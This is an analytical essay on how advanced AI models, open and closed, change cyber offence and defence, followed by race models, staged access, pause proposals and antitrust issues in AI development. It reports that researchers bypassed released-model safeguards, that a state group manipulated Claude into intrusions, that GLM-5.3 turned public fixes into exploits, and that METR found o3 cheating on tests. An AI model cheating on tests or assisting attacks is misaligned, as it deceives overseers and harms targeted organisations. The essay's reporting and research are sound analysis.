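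Real networks are harder to attack than this one, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its builders had deliberately left open. The comparison also understates how useful Kimi K3 is to a criminal. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users can't do, while Kimi K3 helped with attacks without being modified.

Two months later, Anthropic announced that an open model had come close to Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports their figures. Using flaws in the same part of Chrome, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3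 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, whereas GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed on all of them.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial reason to describe open models as dangerous. But its claim of near parity also makes its own restricted model look less special, and Epoch's index, which Anthropic doesn't control, put the two models only five points apart.

The latest test, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), covers longer attacks. It found the two models about equal on three new simulated networks with better defences than the old one. Neither completed the hardest network AISI tried. So by November, open models had probably caught up with the older Mythos Preview on long attacks too. The forecast was about right for long attacks, but one or two months too late for building exploits.

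### Staged access

Staged access is an attempt to use the lag by giving defenders a powerful model first. Anthropic chose staged access over a general release for Mythos Preview, largely because the model was skilled at developing exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn separate flaws into building blocks and combine them into a complete attack.

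Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, two months after the first partners got Mythos Preview, a model of the same class. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By the autumn, both Anthropic and OpenAI required organizations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes, and gave everyone else models with tighter limits. Google DeepMind gave partners Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released it publicly on 13 October, a 13-day head start that left little time for repairs.

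Zhipu adopted part of the same approach. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August that the company would share GLM-5.3 with selected partners for about two weeks before releasing it. One observer told them he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

The safeguards in the released model gave little protection. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and Vonk estimates that removing them would cost about $1,200.

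The first Glasswing partners had a head start of nearly five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, but those that joined in June had less than three. Much of the head start went into finding flaws that maintainers still hadn't patched by November.

### Who is left out, and who decides?

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes Project Glasswing as limited to "a few major technology companies". Small organizations still benefit when those companies repair widely used software. A village clinic, for example, is safer once Microsoft has patched Windows. But nobody in the programme will scan the booking system that a local programmer wrote for the clinic ten years ago.

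Open models partly solve this problem. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too, and the clinic's programmer can download it without asking anyone's permission. It may be better suited to defence than one would expect from its exploit scores. Baptista and Chen reported that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was behind at exploiting them, and a defender can often repair a flaw without a full exploit. The clinic still needs someone with the time and skill to check the findings.

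Critics also object that a private company chose who got protection first. No public body approved the April list, and Anthropic had commercial relationships with some of the companies on it. A government could choose instead, as the White House's June order partly allows, but the American government was hardly ready to. In late June, infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

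Restricting access could also help foreign competitors. SecureWorld's *Alert* describes a warning from the security researcher Niels Provos and Saif Khan, who used to work on export-control policy, that limits on American models won't stop the capability from spreading unless there is a plan for when rivals build open alternatives. Without such a plan, they argue, Chinese companies will supply the open models while American defenders go without the best tools. This is a strong objection to shutting a model off from everyone, as the government did in June, but a weaker one to staged access, which gives defenders the tools first.

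### Can rivals copy the model?

A rival can learn from a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to give similar ones. For example, it could ask the stronger model to explain 100,000 pieces of faulty code, then train its own model on the explanations.

Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) presents this as unproven and notes that Zhipu didn't respond to a request for comment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. That would make sense if the public models it learned from had refused to write exploits, because it would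 then have had no examples from them to learn from.

If so, safeguards and restricted access slow copying, but not for long, as GLM-5.3 shows. Zhipu either found enough material elsewhere or developed the skill itself. Other American companies were also close behind Anthropic. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on the UK institute's expert-level security tasks, and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Both models date from April. When several companies reach an ability in the same month, one company's caution delays the ability's spread only if the others are cautious too.

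By June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, apparently no longer thought it possible to keep these abilities from malicious users. Uren (2026) infers this from their joint warning in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The claim in Uren's title was premature, since the open models of June were well behind Mythos at building exploits, but by September it was much closer to the truth.

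### What have states and criminals done with AI so far?

Attackers were using AI before Mythos existed. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group manipulated Claude into trying to break into about 30 organizations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret.

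The campaign was unusual in scale, but misuse was common. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These are only some of the accounts it banned. The figure doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or how many would have happened without AI.

The apparently Chinese campaign that exploited the PHP flaws in autumn 2026 also seems to have used AI. But the large wave of attacks that many people expected from open models hadn't appeared by early October. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

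The lack of known attacks weakens the argument only a little, because spies and thieves may need months to use a new tool and victims often discover a break-in long afterwards. Even then, victims seldom learn which model the attacker used. Anthropic could count the 832 accounts attackers used because their requests had to go to Anthropic's computers. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own machine leaves no such record, so a lack of known attacks is weaker evidence that none happened for open models than for closed ones.

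### Does more capability favour attack or defence?

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. In their simple models of land invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment favours attackers when total investment is low and defenders when it is high. They thought this could help predict the effects of AI where it mainly does more of what people already do.

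A small example shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance *p* of finding any one of them. The defender repairs a share *f* of the flaws it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender hasn't repaired it:

usable flaws = 100 × *p* × (1 − *f* × *p*)

The table compares a defender who repairs everything it finds (*f* = 1) with one who repairs an eighth of it, roughly the share of Anthropic's open-source reports that had a patch by November:

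| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if it repairs one in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

When both sides search badly, the attacker finds almost nothing. As both improve, the attacker finds many flaws that the defender has missed. When both are nearly perfect, the defender finds almost every flaw, leaving the attacker little to use.

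The right-hand column never reaches that last stage. The number of usable flaws starts to fall only when *p* passes 1/(2*f*), and since *p* can't exceed 100%, this can happen only if the defender repairs more than half of the flaws it finds. A large company that patches its own code within weeks may already benefit from better models, while a volunteer project with a long queue of reports becomes easier to attack.

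In the same example, staged access could raise the defender's chance of finding each flaw to 50% while the attacker's stays at 10%. If the defender repairs everything it finds, the attacker has 5 usable flaws. That number rises to 25 once the attacker also reaches 50%, but stays at 5 if the defender has reached 90% by then. A single head start therefore wears off, and defenders need to keep getting better models before attackers do.

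Real attackers and defenders don't search independently, though the example assumes they do. They often use similar models, which tend to find the same flaws, and this helps whoever searches first. The example also assumes that every repair is immediate, an assumption that matters a great deal for open-source software.

### When a repair helps the attacker

Open-source developers often publish a fix in the program's code before they release the new version to users. Attackers can study the fix during this time, which is called the patch gap.

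Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an open model could do this. They gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each of six recent Firefox versions came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack in an offline copy of the browser. It succeeded against all six, at about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A person who visited the attacker's page would have lost files without clicking on anything. The Firefox work cost over $100,000 in total, mostly for preparation that an attacker would also have to pay for in some form.

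Ament and colleagues spent about as much trying the same approach against Chrome, but it failed. This suggests that good defences still matter, but the researchers warn that a stronger open model or better instructions might succeed. No company that hosted GLM-5.3 for them refused the work.

These results favour attackers in the short run, because each published fix gives them a clue to the flaw it repairs, and a project may suddenly publish hundreds of fixes. Ament and colleagues don't claim to know how open models will change the overall balance. Defenders can also shorten the patch gap by keeping each fix private until it is ready to go out and by releasing new versions more often. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

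### Will the flaws run out?

In the long run, defenders win only if software has few enough flaws to repair. Fixing 90 serious flaws leaves attackers with much less to work with if a program has 100, but makes almost no difference if it has 100,000.

Researchers could estimate the number from how often two searches find the same flaw, as biologists do when they count fish by catching, marking and releasing them. If two teams each find *a* and *b* flaws, and *k* of these are the same, the total is roughly:

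total = *a* × *b* / *k*

Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws in a program. The formula gives a total of about 200 flaws if 50 of their findings are the same, and about 2,000 if only 5 are. Teams that use similar models will find the same flaws more often than by chance, so the formula will tend to give too low a total. Outsiders can't yet apply it to the largest searches, because Anthropic keeps the details of most of its unpatched findings secret.

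Available evidence suggests that many flaws remain. In August, four months after Glasswing began, Zhipu said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, an average of about nine per project. It rated 1,097 of them medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). These are Zhipu's own figures, and Anthropic may already have found some of the flaws.

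Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix many flaws in Firefox in the spring, but GLM-5.3's attacks on the most recent versions in the autumn relied on another unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which patched it on 27 October.

The evidence from curl is more encouraging. AI tools kept finding vulnerabilities in it throughout 2026, but the five found in November's scan were minor. This could mean the worst flaws in a small, carefully maintained program are running out. A browser is far larger and changes constantly, and every change can add flaws unless its developers catch them before release.

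## Does a race lead developers to do less for safety?

Defenders need time to repair flaws, and alignment researchers need time to test their methods. A race gives developers a reason to allow less time for both. The theoretical case for this worry is stronger than the experimental evidence. The theory also explains why a developer with a large lead can be careful without falling behind.

### A race on paper

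Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow it down:

score = *c* − *s*

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, while its rival has a capability of 0.7 and chooses 0.3. The less capable rival wins by 0.4 to 0.3, and its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

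The payoffs depend on how the teams feel about one another:

| What happens | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins, and its AI works | 1 |
| A rival wins, and the rival's AI works | 1 − *e* |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The *e* stands for enmity. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. The calculation is simplest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

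If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *s* × *e* × *d*/µ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *d*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when:

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives 1 or more, every team takes every precaution. When µ and *e* are both 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams would each choose 0.2.

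### Rivals, hostility and knowledge

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, they produce these chances of disaster, which are illustrations and not forecasts:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
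| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk rises with the number of rivals, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless. It also rises with enmity between teams, because losing to a rival is then worse.

Knowing where they stand in a race can also lead teams to cut corners on safety. A team that knows it is weak sees that it can win only by cutting corners, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut them to stay in front. A team that doesn't know its own strength or its rivals' has neither reason. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now publish test scores for each new model, so they know far more about where they stand.

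Adding teams can lower the risk. If capability matters much more than cutting corners (µ = 5), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

The risk falls as µ rises, whatever the teams know, because carelessness then gives a team less of an advantage. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that people could do much to change µ, which depends mostly on the technology. They thought people could do more to reduce enmity, by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

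### What the model leaves out

In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, and precautions only slow the team down. Real companies can react to each other for years, and some precautions help them sell their products. A bank won't pay for an AI agent that deletes its records, so the agent's developer has a commercial reason to prevent that even in a race. The developer has much less reason to study whether a model will stay honest once it is far more capable, because no customer can check. A race is therefore most likely to reduce the safety work that buyers don't notice.

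Later models change some of these assumptions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) surveys versions in which developers differ from one another, face regulation, or are rewarded for good behaviour. Other models examine uncertainty and information in races between countries. In many of these models, racing can still make unsafe development attractive, but a model can show only what follows from its assumptions.

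### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han therefore tested how people behave. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units of game money, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

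The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90% than with one of 60%, and that those who liked gambling would play differently from those who didn't. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels, and 64% of the time in a version added later with a maximum of 10%.

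The payoffs help explain why even the highest risk didn't make people cautious. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player needs only one Unsafe choice to win the whole prize instead of half. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries a 10% risk of a setback.

The researchers afterwards looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe too were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis. That would raise a 50% chance to between 65% and 70%. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which accounts for lasting differences between pairs, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

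The evidence for the paper's title is even weaker. Falling behind had a statistically significant effect in only one version of the main analysis (p = 0.048), and only after both players had chosen Safe. In that case, each extra step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. In two simpler versions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

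The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour competition caused. Unlike people playing for £2, companies have lawyers, regulators and reputations to consider, which might make them more careful. But the players risked only their own winnings, while an AI company's mistake could harm millions of people who never agreed to the risk, and this might make companies less careful. The experiment is modest evidence that people copy a rival's shortcuts, but it provides little evidence of how often companies take them.

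### Less time for AI to help

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race could do particular damage to the plan of using AI for safety research. They use Carlsmith's framework, in which safety work has to keep ahead of capabilities. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.

If development runs twice as fast, each model has half as long to do safety research before a more capable one replaces it. Competition also gives companies a reason to put more of their AI labour into capabilities. Suppose a company that isn't racing uses each model for 12 months and gives 30% of its AI labour to safety, while a racing company allows six months and 10%. The last column shows how long the company's whole AI workforce would need to do the same amount of safety work:

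| Case | Time with each model | Share of labour for safety | Safety work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 12 months | 30% | 3.6 months |
| Less time only | 6 months | 30% | 1.8 months |
| Smaller share only | 12 months | 10% | 1.2 months |
| Race | 6 months | 10% | 0.6 months |

The racing company does one sixth as much safety work before it has to deal with the next model, so it would need six times as much AI labour in total to make up the difference. In this example, the smaller share of labour spent on safety reduces safety work more than the lost time does, and a company can increase that share without slowing down.

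Extra labour can't replace every lost month, however. Six months is plenty for searches like those in Anthropic's August study, but testing whether a model stays honest through eight months of use takes at least eight months, no matter how many AI copies work on it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of finding out whether a model is dangerous. The findings are useful only if the company can then stop, so a company that can't risk delaying its next model gains little from them.

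People who favour racing reply that slower development would also slow alignment research, which needs advanced models to study and to use as research tools. But if the danger comes from the company's next model, slowing down delays that danger too, and the amount of safety work done before that model arrives matters more than how soon the work is done.

The reply is stronger for software repair, because criminals can attack a hospital with the models they already have, whether or not AI companies slow down. The hospital therefore benefits from getting a better repair tool sooner.

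### Can a careful leader do more for safety?

The main argument for racing is that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, so it is better for a careful developer to build it first. A careful developer that is well ahead can stop to test its model, fix the problems it finds and still finish first. If it holds back before it has a lead, others take the lead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, warns that if a slowdown lets the least cautious developers catch up, "it could leave everyone less safe".

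The mathematical race supports part of this argument. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To win, the second team would have to choose a safety level at least Δ below the leader's, which would give it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*). It has no reason to challenge the leader as long as the leader's safety is no higher than:

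*s* = Δ / *e*

A leader that is ahead by 0.1 in a race with an enmity of 0.5 can therefore maintain a safety level of only 0.2. If it is ahead by 0.4, it can maintain 0.8. A larger lead allows more safety, as does a less hostile rival.

But leads in a crowded race are usually small. In the model, the average gap between the top two teams is µ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five. Real leads are short too. OpenAI and Anthropic had models with similar hacking skills in the same month of 2026, and open-weight models were a few months behind. Cotra thought the plan of using AI for safety would take at least six months to a year, which is longer than most developers could take without losing first place.

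A lead can also disappear suddenly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies can't yet stop the best-equipped governments from stealing a model's weights. A rival government might also sabotage a company's data centres if it thought the company was about to win. A company that wants to rely on its lead therefore has to use some of it to improve security.

The company also has to use its lead for safety. A company that has spent years telling investors it will stay in front may find it hard to stop racing. OpenAI's alignment team didn't get the computing power it had been promised, even when OpenAI was a leader. Each company may also believe that it is the careful one. If three companies speed up for that reason, at least two of them are wrong and have made the race faster with no benefit to safety.

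### The race between countries

Many people make the same argument about the United States and China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the reasoning with a table of payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters. These are the payoffs to one of the two countries:

| | The rival doesn't race | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The country doesn't race** | 3 | 0 |
| **The country races** | 4 | 2 |

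Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Yet both would prefer that neither raced, because each would then get 3 instead of 2. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think advocates of racing underestimate its dangers, so they lower the value of a race to each country from 2 to 1. This doesn't change either country's best choice, because a race is still better than losing, which has a value of 0. To change that choice, a race would have to be worse than losing. It would be if it were likely to end in human extinction, but they leave this possibility aside.

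They rely more on the claim that a country can influence whether its rival races. If the United States races because it expects China to, China may start racing for the same reason. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, the United States could start a race with China that might not otherwise happen. But outsiders can't be sure what a government is planning, and those plans can change quickly once a rival looks close to success.

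A careful developer has a reason to avoid falling far behind, since it can't set an example if it is in last place. It has less reason to speed up, because going faster leaves less time for safety work and may push its rivals to speed up too.

### Sharing safety research

Companies could do more safety work without slowing down if they shared it. In the example above, each racing company did 0.6 months' worth. Five such companies that shared everything and duplicated nothing would have 3 months' worth between them, almost as much as the company that wasn't racing. They would lose some of this because a method that works on one company's model may fail on another's.

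In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, though only on models that were already public (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Felstead suggests that companies could also tell each other about accidents and near misses, exchange alignment methods, and pool computing power for safety tests. They would need to limit what they shared, because knowing how close a rival is may make companies less careful, as in the mathematical race. For example, a company could explain how it made a model more honest without revealing when its next model will be ready.

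American antitrust law forbids rivals to make agreements that restrain trade, which makes some companies nervous about cooperating. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output regardless of their purpose. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Joint safety tests have a good chance of being allowed under that approach, but an agreement to delay new models looks much more like a limit on output.

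Felstead examines four kinds of pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed for when a model turns out to have dangerous abilities:

| Kind of pause | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
| Agreed | Companies sign a contract to pause if any model fails its tests | High |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs with the same auditor, who tells them all to pause if one model fails | Uncertain |
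| Required by law | The government orders the pause | None |

There is a real risk that a race will lead developers to do less for safety. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of four of the biggest AI developers endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Six days later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. They argue that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

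AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao also call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate suggests. The antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption, but many wanted clearer guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for rules that limit competition.

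Guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to share tests, methods and accident reports. It is less likely to protect an agreement to stop developing better models, so a legal requirement would be a safer basis for such a pause and would also apply to companies that didn't want to join.

### Slowing down together

A coordinated pause would deal directly with the fear of falling behind. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and sets out what a pause would need:

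1. Several well-funded developers, in more than one country, agree to stop under the same conditions.
2. Each can verify that the others have stopped.
3. The agreement says what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It could pause alone immediately, but it argues that this would achieve much less because another company would take the lead.

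Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public days before calling for a pause. The filing may be a reason to question the company's motives, but it doesn't affect whether a pause would work.

Verification is the hardest condition to meet. Anthropic notes that a developer can hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo. The payoffs in the race between countries can show how good the inspectors would have to be, if the numbers are treated as real amounts. Suppose each side gets 3 while the pause holds. A side that secretly keeps going gets 4 if nobody notices, but only 1 if inspectors catch it and the race starts again. If *q* is the chance of getting caught, cheating pays when:

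4 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* > 3

Cheating is worthwhile whenever *q*, the chance of getting caught, is below one third. If winning in secret is worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors have to catch at least 78% of cheating to make it not worthwhile. Inspections therefore have to be better when people expect AI to become more powerful, because winning is then worth more.

Nobody has inspections of that quality yet. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown.

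Six American companies have promised to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The promises are voluntary, set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and don't commit a company to pause if its model fails. But auditors who learn to inspect one company's work could later help to verify an agreement among several.

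Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed a shorter pause, in which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. This is according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. The White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

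A 90-day wait would give the racing company in the earlier example nine months with each model instead of six. If it still gave safety only 10% of its AI labour, its safety work would rise from 0.6 to 0.9 months' worth of that labour. If it raised that share to 60% for the extra three months, when the new model couldn't work on its successor, the total would be 2.4 months' worth, four times the original amount.

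## What has rushed deployment done so far?

By December 2026 there was good evidence that competition had weakened some companies' safety promises, and thinner evidence that it had shortened their tests. AI agents had also broken into other organizations' computers, but no published investigation had shown that haste was the cause.

People who blame rushed deployment for harm are making three claims: competition shortens testing, shorter testing lets faults through, and early faults are hard to undo. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of AI risks, asserts that races create pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. Even if that is right, the other two claims could be wrong, since a company could hurry its tests and still find every serious fault, or find a fault late and fix it quickly.

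### Has competition shortened testing?

The best-known reports date from April 2025, when OpenAI was about to release its o3 model. METR, an outside group that tested o3, disclosed that it had only limited time to do so. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* also cites a Financial Times report that some testers got less than a week for safety checks on a major release. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. The Decoder mentions similar reports that the company had cut its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4.

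OpenAI was automating part of its testing, so fewer days didn't necessarily mean fewer tests. A computer can do in a day what would take people weeks. Even in the short time it had, METR found a serious problem. It reported that o3 had a "high propensity" to cheat on tests in sophisticated ways, even when this plainly went against what users and OpenAI wanted. A longer test might have shown how often o3 would do this in ordinary use.

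AI development can also move faster than testing. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge. The company therefore can't show that the risk is low, but the quick tests don't prove that it is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. Nobody cut the trial short, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

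### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' written rules show the influence of competition more clearly. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it follows when a model might be dangerous. Under the new version, OpenAI may loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do four things if it ever used this clause:

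1. Confirm that the risks in the outside world have really changed.
2. Announce the adjustment publicly.
3. Check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. Keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause. Its weakest part is the check on overall risk, which becomes easier to meet the worse a rival behaves. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model probably adds less risk than the first did.

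In February 2026, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the update the policy's most significant yet. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. One executive said it made no sense to make one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

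Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues against pausing alone because a careful developer that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. It gave up its promise to pause alone because it thought keeping it was likely to become a problem.

Anthropic also had reasons besides competition. It had found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. It also thought that the strictest protections, such as security that could stop the best-equipped spy agencies, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

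The version in force since July 2026 contains three commitments that depend on what rivals do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
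| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The theory of races predicts the most danger in that case, and leads among the top developers have been short. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations that the commitments don't cover, but it hasn't promised to.

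### OpenAI's slowdown

Companies can still slow down under competition. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had stated that the company's most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity, even without safeguards.

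OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It extended its automated monitoring to many more internal tests, which added roughly 20% to the compute used by the work it monitored. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was also revising its Preparedness Framework. The company thus tightened its rules when it might have used the 2025 clause as an excuse to loosen them.

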